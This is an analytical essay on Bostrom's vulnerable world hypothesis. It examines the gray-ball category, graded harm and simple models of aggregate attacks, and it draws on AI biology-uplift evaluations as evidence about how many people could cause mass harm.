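# Gray balls and types of vulnerability: does Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis allow for degrees of harm?

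## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis, and why are degrees of harm a problem for it?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance have changed drastically by then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a working paper he circulated in 2018 and published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019.

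Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, gray balls are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn many balls so far, most of them white and some gray, but no black ones. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about which balls they draw. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things. Bostrom's use of "technology" includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines, so any of these could in principle be a black ball.

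### Easy nukes

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb that works this way turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. In Bostrom's alternative history, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough.

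In this scenario, Szilard would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, which would have spread the idea further. The United States government might have banned nuclear physics, but physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed it. Scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would hardly have worked either, because glass, metal and batteries are so common. Sooner or later, somebody would have destroyed a city out of nihilism or curiosity, or for ransom or revenge, and others would have done the same.

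In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, subject to police raids, paid informants and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can build one.

Bostrom counts the actual discovery of nuclear weapons as a gray ball because few actors have obtained them. At the time of the paper, nine states had them, and no non-state group was believed ever to have had one. The bomb he imagines is just as destructive as the real one and differs only in how much money, skill and time it takes to make. Any number of intermediate cases lie between a bomb that takes a national industry and one that takes a battery, and somewhere among them the ball changes from gray to black.

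### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom first states the hypothesis metaphorically, as the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. His exact version is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom calls the kind of world order we have now the "semi-anarchic default condition" and defines it by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states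 or protecting global commons, particularly where vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, for money, power, status or comfort, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would do things that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly as a result.

The residual explains why Bostrom asks for preventive policing. Ordinary law enforcement relies largely on the threat of punishment, which does not stop someone who accepts that the act will ruin them. For most crimes, a society can live with the few people it fails to deter, but it could not if each of them were able to destroy a city.

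Bostrom also defines "devastation", as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or as a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is more than 1.2 billion people. He mentions that setting the threshold at existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, would produce a different hypothesis. He chooses the lower threshold because he thinks that harm well short of extinction would already justify drastic preventive measures. Under the exact definition, then, a technology need only devastate civilization, not destroy it as a black ball does in the urn picture, and a civilization that lost 15 percent of its people could well survive and recover.

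Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, each with a nickname taken from an imagined example:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to use that ability.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation.
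- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical form of matter): a technology carries a hidden risk, so that devastation follows by accident when someone discovers it.

### What Bostrom claims for it

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis describes what happens by default, and people may change the default, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. He lists four ways they might try: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two, so success would depend mostly on policing and governance. Even there, he concludes only that the hypothesis gives *a* reason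 to favor stronger surveillance and stronger global institutions. He leaves open whether they would be desirable on balance, and he writes almost nothing about their downsides because he considers these already well known.

Bostrom does claim that the hypothesis and its related concepts are useful because they bring out considerations that people would otherwise overlook. His main aim is to supply a good way of thinking about dangerous technology, so an objection to how he sorts the balls challenges his main contribution. The same objection would be a quibble if he were mainly trying to show that a black ball exists.

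### The objection from graded harm

The complaint is that the hypothesis is either true or false, depending on whether the urn holds a black ball, while harm comes in degrees. A disaster can kill any number of people, from none to everyone. Economic losses can be shallow or deep and can last a month or a century. The probability of a disaster can be anything between zero and one.

A little notation makes the point more exact. Let D be the badness of the worst event that a given level of technology brings about under the semi-anarchic default condition, and let d* be the badness of Bostrom's benchmark event. Then the hypothesis is true if continued development leads to some level of technology at which

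Pr(D ≥ d*) ≈ 1,

that is, at which an event at least as bad as the benchmark is close to certain. This formula has two cutoffs in it. One is d*, which Bostrom fixes with his two figures. The other is the probability that counts as "extremely likely", to which he gives no number. Everything else about D drops out.

Suppose one technology is certain to kill 14 percent of the world's people, a second 16 percent, and a third everyone. Judged by deaths alone, the first falls short of devastation. The other two count equally as devastating, even though the second technology's death toll is far closer to the first's than to the third's.

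A technology certain to kill 16 percent of the world's population would make the hypothesis true, but one with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone would not by itself, because it does not make devastation extremely likely. Yet the expected number of deaths from the second technology is nearly twice as high, and most people who care about the survival of humanity would fear it far more.

Bostrom's wording is "at least as bad as", so the two figures serve as benchmarks on a single scale of badness. A very deep collapse of world GDP could therefore qualify even if it lasted nine years rather than more than ten. This weakens versions of the complaint that rely on a collapse being slightly too short, but the definition still sets a cutoff on the scale.

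A cutoff is also not enough reason to reject a classification. Most countries legally make people adults on a particular birthday, even though little about them changes overnight. We accept this because a person either may vote or may not, so the line has to fall somewhere. Bostrom can defend his cutoff in a similar way. He wants to know whether the default condition is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic steps needed to leave it, and that decision requires a yes or no answer.

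The strength of this defense depends on whether the steps must be taken all together or not at all. There is some reason to doubt this, since a state can watch its citizens a little more or a great deal more, and treaties can be weak or strong. Bostrom remarks in a note that anarchy is a matter of degree, and the word "sufficiently" in his definition suggests the same. If the remedy also comes in degrees, a society facing a technology just short of devastating would presumably want a remedy just short of drastic, and a test that only separates black balls from all others would not help it choose one.

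### Who has made the objection

Several writers have come close to this objection without quite stating it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) comes closest, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its own extinction near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He chooses not to define the friendly world as the plain negation of the vulnerable one because he prefers two positions that are each interesting in themselves, with "a continuum of positions" between them. He later repeats that this is a continuum rather than a dichotomy, but observes that many views on governing technology still take one side or the other.

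This concedes that there are degrees, but Nielsen's continuum runs between two views about how likely ruin is. A world with even odds of ruin would fall somewhere in the middle. He does not address how large the harm would be, and a technology that was certain to kill a tenth of humanity has no obvious place on the continuum.

Other critics object to the urn on different grounds. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, finds it "quite suspicious" as a model of the real world because the draws are random. He believes that researchers could map the space of possible technologies and find the black balls before anyone draws them. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that white and gray balls could accumulate until civilization collapses, even if no one draws a black ball.

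In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's working paper by asking for measurements. Many people in the technology world were saying that small groups can do more and more damage, but Hanson had not seen a data series that showed this trend. He later added a comment by Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Both men treated destructive power as a quantity that can be plotted against time, as someone who took degrees of harm seriously would want to, though neither was objecting to Bostrom's categories.

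The same form of argument has been published against another of Bostrom's ideas, Maxipok, the principle that people who want to improve the long-term future should put reducing existential risk above everything else. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that this exclusive focus would make sense if likely futures were "dichotomous in value", but that they are not. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, they describe the view they reject as the view that most outcomes are "either near-worthless or near-best". Their argument is about a rule for setting priorities, so it does not automatically apply to the urn, but it raises the closely related worry that a two-way division hides differences that ought to affect what people do.

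### Graded inputs and a yes-or-no output

The objection can mean two things, and the replies differ. A critic may think that Bostrom ignores small and moderate harms when he decides whether a world is vulnerable. Or the critic may accept that he considers them but object that he reports only a yes or no.

An exam with a pass mark of 50 shows the difference between grading the inputs and grading the result. The examiner gives partial credit on every question, so enough half-right answers add up to a pass. But the result is only "pass" or "fail", so a candidate with 49 marks gets the same result as a candidate with 12. Someone could rightly complain that the result doesn't show the gap between 49 and 12, however finely the examiner marked the paper, but not that the examiner ignored half-right answers.

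Bostrom writes that for Type-1 vulnerabilities, the more destructive a single incident is, the less easy it has to be to cause for the world to count as vulnerable. Ease and destructiveness both vary by degrees, and more of one can make up for less of the other, but he still treats the vulnerability as either present or absent.

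## What exactly is a gray ball?

Bostrom uses the word "gray" only three times in his paper, and he never defines it as carefully as he defines "devastation". He first uses it when describing the urn, from which people have drawn "various shades of gray (moderately harmful ones and mixed blessings)" as well as white balls. He next applies it to nuclear fission, writing that "we pulled out a gray ball that time". Much later, when discussing possible countermeasures, he calls restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure a great way to mitigate "some kinds of (gray-ball) threats", though it fails where the ingredients are already available everywhere.

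Bostrom's words in brackets describe two different scales, though his phrase "various shades" suggests a single scale from white to black. A defender of Bostrom is likely to cite that phrase in response to the objection from graded harm.

### Size of harm and balance of harm

"Moderately harmful" describes how much damage a technology does, while "mixed blessing" describes how that damage compares with the benefits. If h is a technology's total harm and b is its total benefit, a ball is moderately harmful when h falls in a middle range, whatever b is. It is a mixed blessing when h and b are both substantial, and the net benefit, b − h, can then be positive or negative.

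Reading "moderately harmful" as "somewhat harmful on balance" would not put all the colors on a single scale, because Bostrom defines black by destruction alone. Measured by b − h, white balls would be well above zero, mixed blessings near it and moderately harmful technologies below it, but a black ball would not have to be far below zero. An invention that cured every disease but by default also killed a fifth of humanity would meet his benchmark for devastation. He gives a more realistic case in a TED interview, *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019). According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, he calls geoengineering "really great" as a way to combat global warming, but adds that nobody should want it to become so easy that any random person could alter the climate. A cooling technique that anyone could use might do a great deal of good and still be a black ball.

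The border between white and gray balls depends on the balance of benefit and harm, while the border between gray and black depends only on harm. Three examples show how much these two measures can differ.

Fission ranks high for harm. Fission bombs destroyed two cities, and at the peak of the Cold War the superpowers had 70,000 warheads between them. Whether those arsenals already amount to a vulnerability depends on probability, which is discussed below. The balance of benefit and harm is harder to judge, since it depends on how much one values nuclear power and how likely one thinks nuclear war is. FBK Magazine's *The dark side of scientific progress* (2023), an explainer from an Italian research institute, gives fission as the standard example of a gray ball because it brought clean energy as well as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which explains why it is not a white ball.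 Bostrom's own reason, that bombs turned out to be hard to make, explains why it is not a black ball, and would hold even if nobody had ever built a nuclear power station.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a milder case. They were useful to industry, but they damaged the ozone layer and are also potent greenhouse gases. Governments phased them out through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. CFCs did real good and moderate harm, so they are gray on either reading.

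Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario is an example of a weapon that is harmful but weak. Five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction, so the scenario "might not quite rise" to a civilizational vulnerability. If the method also has no peaceful use, b is close to zero and the balance is negative from the start. Fission in general has given states the means to do far more damage, but it has also given them electricity. The weak weapon therefore has a worse balance than fission, though it can do less damage. Both balls are gray, and Bostrom offers no way to tell which is darker.

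Bostrom allows that access controls could help against some black balls, so a ball can't be gray just because such controls help against it. His remark about restricting materials might suggest this third definition, with gray covering any threat that ordinary controls can contain, and it fits fission, since governments can guard plutonium and enriched uranium. But in the policy summary at the head of the paper, he writes that targeted measures could give partial protection against "a limited set of possible black balls", and one of his examples is limiting access to some advanced biotechnology instruments.

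### Why gray does not mean uncertain

People often take a gray ball to be one whose effects nobody yet knows, and Bostrom is partly responsible. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a later magazine article by Bostrom and van der Merwe, describes the gray balls as "a mix of good and bad, whose net effect is difficult to estimate". It drops the phrase "moderately harmful", as Bostrom had in the TED interview, where he mentions only "mixed blessings". Without that phrase, the weak weapon has no color, because it is neither beneficial nor mixed nor black.

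Even in the article, though, the difficulty is in estimating whether a technology's benefits outweigh its harms, which is a different problem from not knowing what the technology can do. A historian could know everything that fission has done so far and still struggle to say whether the good outweighs the bad, because it is unclear how many years of electricity would make up for a destroyed city.

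Bostrom and van der Merwe, like the original paper, call fission gray because physicists found that the materials for a nuclear bomb are very hard to get. In 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build one. In the interview, Bostrom imagines that baking sand in a microwave oven had been enough, and asks how anyone could have known otherwise before doing the physics. If gray meant "uncertain", fission would have been gray in 1933 and would have changed color once physicists had worked out the answer.

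Uncertainty therefore applies to balls of every color. A scientist who comes across a strange new effect might give it a 70 percent chance of being white, 25 percent of being gray and 5 percent of being black. These numbers describe the scientist's knowledge. They do not make the ball 5 percent black, and further research could show it to be harmless. (A technology that carries a hidden risk of disaster raises a separate problem, about how probable devastation has to be.)

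### The amended urn

Bostrom allows for this kind of partial knowledge by changing the metaphor in a passage on differential technological development, the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He points out that the policy makes little sense with the original urn, where every ball's color is a complete surprise, because nobody can put off drawing the black balls without some idea of which ones they are.

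Bostrom therefore suggests that the balls have different textures, and that texture is correlated with color, so people can get clues about a ball's color by touch before they pull it out. Strings or elastic bands might connect some of the balls, so that one ball drags others out with it. The urn would be "highly tubular", because some technologies have to come before others, and no society is likely to have both jet planes and flint axes. A crowd of people would be reaching in for money, fame and citations, rather than a single hand.

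The textures provide foresight because the probability that a ball is black given its texture, Pr(black | texture), can differ from the share of black balls in the whole urn. This probability comes in degrees, but a rough ball with a 40 percent chance of being black is still either black or not.

The strings represent dependence between technologies, which is an older idea. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the parts of technology are too "intertwined" for anyone to suppress only the obnoxious ones. He thought that in the long run, only ending all technological progress would suppress them. He also observed that attempts to separate military science from open science work for perhaps five years. If he was right, the balls are tightly linked, and knowing a ball's texture is less useful than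 it sounds, because people who want a white ball may have to take the black one attached to it.

Restraint is harder when many people draw from the urn, because if one careful researcher leaves a suspicious ball alone, somebody else may take it. With all these changes to the urn, people can know more about the next ball and have less control over it. But the changes don't grade the ball's harm any more finely than before, so they don't help a critic who wants degrees of harm.

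The passage on textures and strings does matter for Ćirković's criticism of the metaphor. He writes that Bostrom begins with the black ball and "almost never deviates" from it, though he concedes in a footnote that this passage is "a mild deviation". "Mild" seems too weak, because the textures remove the randomness that Ćirković objects to. The map of technologies he proposes, which he compares to a good mechanic's mental map of a car, would be a way of reading the textures and tracing the strings. He also says that Bostrom mentions "technology policy" only once, which is a slip, since Bostrom's policy summary opens with those words.

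Ćirković is right that Bostrom makes little use of the amended urn. Bostrom introduces it for one strategy, gives it a paragraph, and then returns to a world in which a black ball may turn up with hardly any warning. His case for building surveillance in advance relies on that lack of warning. If the textures were easy to read, people could wait until they felt a suspicious ball and prepare for that one. The two disagree about how much anyone can learn from a ball's texture, and neither offers much evidence. Ćirković cites successful forecasting methods for particular industries, such as aerospace, but admits that a full map is far off. His map is also meant to pick out black balls, so he sorts technologies into two groups, as Bostrom does.

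### How color depends on place and time

Bostrom's historical examples suggest that a ball's color can differ from one population to another. He writes that the European inventions behind ocean travel and the projection of force could count as "a black-ball event" for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The same inventions brought Europeans land and wealth. Strictly speaking, a black ball destroys the civilization that invents it, so ships and guns were not black balls for Europe.

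Bostrom also mentions societies that may have ruined themselves. According to the geographer Jared Diamond, the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Bostrom treats these as local populations rather than civilizations, and says only that their practices may have been partly to blame. Many other societies have cut down trees without collapsing, so if felling trees was a black ball on Easter Island, it was because of conditions on the island.

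A ball's color also depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom thinks invention has been overwhelmingly good for people overall, but notes that its effect on other animals is harder to assess because modern factory farming mistreats so many of them. A technique that makes meat cheaper, for example, could benefit shoppers while greatly harming chickens.

A ball's color can also change over time. Bostrom speaks of vulnerabilities "opening and closing". In the easy-nukes scenario, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the simple bomb. It closes when technology makes it "reasonably affordable" to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to make the bombs, though existing bombs might outlast the knowledge of how to build them. If no protection is possible, which he thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable for good.

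*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a ball's color depends on which balls came before it, since the easy bomb would never have been a black ball if the protective technology had come first. The essay also argues that having many inventors, which Bostrom treats as a danger, can be a good thing. In its example, an urn holds two balls, one black and the other its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes first half the time, but if they draw both at once, they always have the antidote.

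The argument is sound for two balls, but the advantage shrinks quickly in a larger urn. Suppose there are n balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and people draw them at random in handfuls of k. The two come out together with probability (k − 1)/(n − 1), so the black ball comes out in an earlier handful than its antidote with probability

½ × (n − k)/(n − 1).

With a hundred balls and handfuls of ten, this is about 45 percent, barely better than the 50 percent for drawing one at a time. The essay's second argument, that faster invention shortens the wait for an antidote, does not depend on simultaneous draws. But it helps only if civilization can survive the wait, and both arguments require every black ball to have an antidote, which Bostrom doubts.

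If color depends on circumstances, the earlier formula needs another variable. Let D(x, s) be the badness of the worst event that technology x brings about in circumstances s, with d* as Bostrom's benchmark for devastation. Under the exact definition, x counts as black in s if

Pr(D(x, s) ≥ d*) ≈ 1.

The circumstances include vaccines, bomb shelters, the number of people in cities and many other things that vary by degrees. As defenses improve, D falls gradually, but the color changes all at once. If a partly effective vaccine reduces the toll of an engineered plague from a certain 20 percent of the world's people to 14 percent, the plague goes from black to gray, judged by deaths alone, though it would still kill more than a billion people.

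Bostrom distinguishes closing a vulnerability from *stabilizing* the world against it, which means leaving the semi-anarchic default condition so that the vulnerability never leads to a catastrophe. Stabilizing the world does not change a ball's color. Policing on the scale Bostrom has in mind would stabilize a world with easy nukes by catching every would-be bomber before they could use the bomb. The bomb would still be a black ball, because its color depends on what happens by default. Better shelters, by contrast, could turn it gray.

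### What is the gray category for?

Gray balls play no part in the hypothesis itself, which logically requires only a distinction between black balls and all others. Counting every gray ball as white would not change whether the urn contains a black one. The exact version of the hypothesis does not mention colors. It refers to "a set of capabilities", which leaves open whether several gray balls could be devastating together, but the test is still whether the whole set devastates civilization.

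Bostrom may have included gray balls simply to describe the history of invention accurately. With only white and black, he would have had to call nuclear weapons white, which would have made past inventions look much safer than they were. Fission is also his best evidence that people have been lucky rather than careful, because it could have been a black ball if the physics had been slightly different.

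A more charitable answer is that "gray" marks off the harms that do not call for drastic remedies. Bostrom sets a higher bar for such remedies than his critics sometimes allow. In a note, he calls even the attacks of September 11, 2001 "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his paper. He also says that his argument supports only some kinds of stronger government, such as the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and the power to settle international disputes where failure would devastate civilization. The vulnerable world hypothesis therefore would not justify putting cameras in every home to prevent ordinary terrorism.

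Governments can therefore weigh the harms and benefits of gray balls in the usual way, and Bostrom sometimes does so himself. He advises against research on laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, because easier enrichment would weaken the barriers to nuclear proliferation, and slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for that. He can reach this conclusion by comparing h with b, without deciding whether the method is a black ball.

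This gives the category a sensible purpose, but it makes no use of the "various shades" of gray. Gray balls range from a refrigerant that a treaty could deal with to a weapon certain to kill 14 percent of the world's population, and few people would be content to leave the weapon to ordinary policy.

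## Can many separate attacks add up to devastation?

A technology can be a black ball even if no single use of it comes close to devastating civilization. In a Type-1 vulnerability, the "easy nukes" type, the harm may come from hundreds or thousands of attacks by members of the apocalyptic residual who don't know of one another.

If the average person could make a hydrogen bomb big enough to destroy a metropolis, one person still could not bring down civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and smuggling them into hundreds of cities would remain a formidable job. But Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to, which among billions of people produces a fairly predictable number of attackers. After the first attack, everybody would know that it could be done. The attackers would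 not need to recruit one another or coordinate.

Bostrom describes gray balls as "moderately harmful", but he also writes that a black-ball technology may allow "only moderate amounts of harm per incident", and his example of a moderate amount is the loss of a city. These descriptions are consistent only if "moderately harmful" refers to all the harm a technology does, rather than the harm from each use, so a weapon that destroys one city per use need not be gray.

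### Very easy nukes, moderately easy nukes and bio-doom

In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, any halfwit can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. He has no doubt that this would be a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five people need a year to build a weak bomb. He thinks this might not qualify, although it would make a well-resourced terrorist group much more dangerous. His examples of such groups are Al-Qaeda in 2001 and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

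"Moderately easy bio-doom" also takes five people a year of work, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions when released at a single point. Bostrom counts this as a vulnerability because only one group would have to succeed, and he thinks one probably would within a few years. Both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

Bostrom's two moderately easy weapons take equal effort and differ only in how many people they kill. His two nuclear weapons differ in both effort and yield, since the very easy bomb is thermonuclear and the moderately easy one has a yield of a few kilotons. His examples therefore show that greater harm per attack can turn a gray ball black, but they don't show how much difference ease makes by itself.

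### A formula for the total

Bostrom describes the trade-off between ease and destructiveness in words only. One way to reconstruct it as a formula is

total deaths = N × w × h,

where N is the number of people able to carry out an attack, w is the share of them who are willing to, and h is the number of deaths per attack. By deaths alone, the technology is black if the total reaches Bostrom's 15 percent, or 1.2 billion people out of 8 billion.

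Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If everyone on Earth has access to the weapon and exactly one in a million uses it, there are 8,000 attackers. Together they kill 1.2 billion people if each kills 150,000, which is close to common estimates of the Hiroshima bomb's death toll by the end of 1945.

The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

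| People able | Share willing | Attackers | Deaths per attack | Total deaths | Share of population | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 150,000 | 1.2 billion | 15% | black |
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 140,000 | 1.12 billion | 14% | gray |
| 7.2 billion | 1 in a million | 7,200 | 150,000 | 1.08 billion | 13.5% | gray |
| 8 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 15,000 | 1.2 billion | 15% | black |
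| 8 million | 1 in a million | 8 | 150 million | 1.2 billion | 15% | black |

A weapon that kills 15,000 people per attack can be as black as one that kills 150 million, if enough people use it. But if each of the original 8,000 attackers kills 140,000 people instead of 150,000, the technology changes from black to gray.

The example assumes that everyone has access, that the police stop nobody, that each attacker acts once and that no two attackers kill the same people. In reality, many attackers would probably choose the same famous cities, and a second bomb on a ruined city kills far fewer people than the first. Survivors would also leave the cities, as they do in Bostrom's story. On the other hand, the formula leaves out deaths from famine and fallout, as well as economic collapse, which could meet his benchmark by itself.

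The formula supports Bostrom's doubts about moderately easy nukes. Eight thousand willing people can form at most 1,600 teams of five, so each team's bomb would have to kill 750,000 people. If each killed 140,000, which is generous for a bomb of a few kilotons, the total would be 224 million, or just under 3 percent of the world's population. At that rate, the teams would need more than five years to reach the benchmark, whereas bio-doom needs only one of the 1,600 teams to succeed.

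An easier weapon raises N because more people are able to attack. It also raises w, because somebody who would set off a bomb after an afternoon's work might not spend a year building one with four accomplices. Willingness also depends on how destructive the weapon is. Bostrom thinks that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to hack maliciously, as some have done by disabling a city's services for ransom. A less destructive technology could therefore attract more attackers, and the total harm might fall proportionally less than the harm per attack.

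### How many people are able?

Price is a poor guide to how many people could use a weapon. Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The B83, an American bomb much more powerful than the ones the project built, cost about $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, or roughly $8,000 per kiloton of yield in 2023 dollars. Many rich people could afford a B83, but only a state that already has a nuclear weapons industry and fissile material can get one at that price.

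In biology, researchers have tried to measure ability directly, often by testing how much AI helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time without the usual safety filters. Both groups worked without a teacher on laboratory tasks that modeled one kind of work with viruses.

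Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

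The AI group also did better at completing one task, growing cells in the laboratory. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, about 80 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without. On the other tasks, completion rates did not clearly differ, and AI mainly helped people get further. Hong and colleagues therefore offer step-by-step measures of progress as a template for later studies. The low completion rates also made it easy to miss a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and much more capable models have since replaced them.

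AI developers now assess help with known weapons separately from help with novel ones. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for its next model, Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but doubted, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that the company's method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

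The two levels correspond roughly to the two ends of Bostrom's trade-off. Help with known weapons mainly raises N, the number of people able to attack, while help with novel weapons might raise h, the harm per attack, for a small number of well-resourced teams. N also depends on who can use the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but the public gets Fable, with strong biology safeguards, while only approved organizations can use Mythos.

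CB-1 and CB-2 are cutoffs on a continuous scale of ability. When Anthropic assessed the earlier Mythos 5, it kept the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The cutoff can also move. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had narrowed CB-2 from significant help of any kind to replacing scarce experts, which is harder for a model to do.

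The results behind these decisions come in degrees. Anthropic had teams of experts work on test problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to explain how high such numbers would have to go before it declared that a model had reached CB-2.

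Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes OpenAI's exploratory evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow its latest model can carry out alone. If AI could do such work in a real laboratory, fewer people would be held back by a lack of practical skill, as most of the novices in the 2025 trial were.

None of these studies gives a value for N. They suggest that the number of people able to do harm with biology can grow gradually, while decisions based on the measurements are still yes or no.

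### What would halving the residual do?

The other unknown is how many people are willing to attack. Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million is a guess, and if the true share were one in ten million, each attacker in the example would have to kill 1.5 million people instead of 150,000. Bostrom expects little from government efforts to reduce the share by making people less inclined to violence. He argues that halving the apocalyptic residual would probably cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, leaving aside any indirect effects.

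This is far below the 50% reduction in harm that one might expect from halving the number of attackers, because nobody knows how many attackers a future black-ball technology would need to devastate civilization. It might take thousands, or just one. Bostrom suggests spreading our expectations fairly evenly over the logarithm of that number, so that a requirement between 1 and 10 attackers is about as likely as one between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

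Let A be the number of people who are able and willing to attack, and R the number of attackers needed for devastation. Devastation follows if R is no greater than A. Halving A therefore prevents it only when R lies between A/2 and A. On a scale of powers of ten, this band has a width of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, however large A is. If R is equally likely to fall anywhere in the n powers of ten below A, the share of disasters prevented is

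0.30 / n.

This comes to 10 percent if the range covers three powers of ten, 7.5 percent for four and 5 percent for six, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about logarithms. If the number of attackers required were equally likely to be any whole number up to A, halving the residual would prevent about half of the disasters. A less extreme assumption is that technologies needing few attackers are rarer, because a weapon that lets one person kill a billion people is harder to invent than one that lets a person kill a million. If the possible numbers span four powers of ten, and each tenfold range is half as likely as the next one up, halving the residual prevents about 16 percent of disasters. Bostrom says only that we should "arguably" use a fairly uniform spread on a logarithmic scale, and he gives no evidence from past technologies.

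Bostrom's illustration also fits poorly with his figure of one in a million. He imagines a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, and supposes that the number might as well be ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. At a million deaths each, 1,200 attackers could kill 15 percent of the world's population. If 8,000 people were able and willing, halving their number would leave 4,000, which is still more than enough, so it would prevent no disasters. The illustration yields a reduction of 5 or 10 percent only if most of the residual lacks access to the technology or many of the attacks fail.

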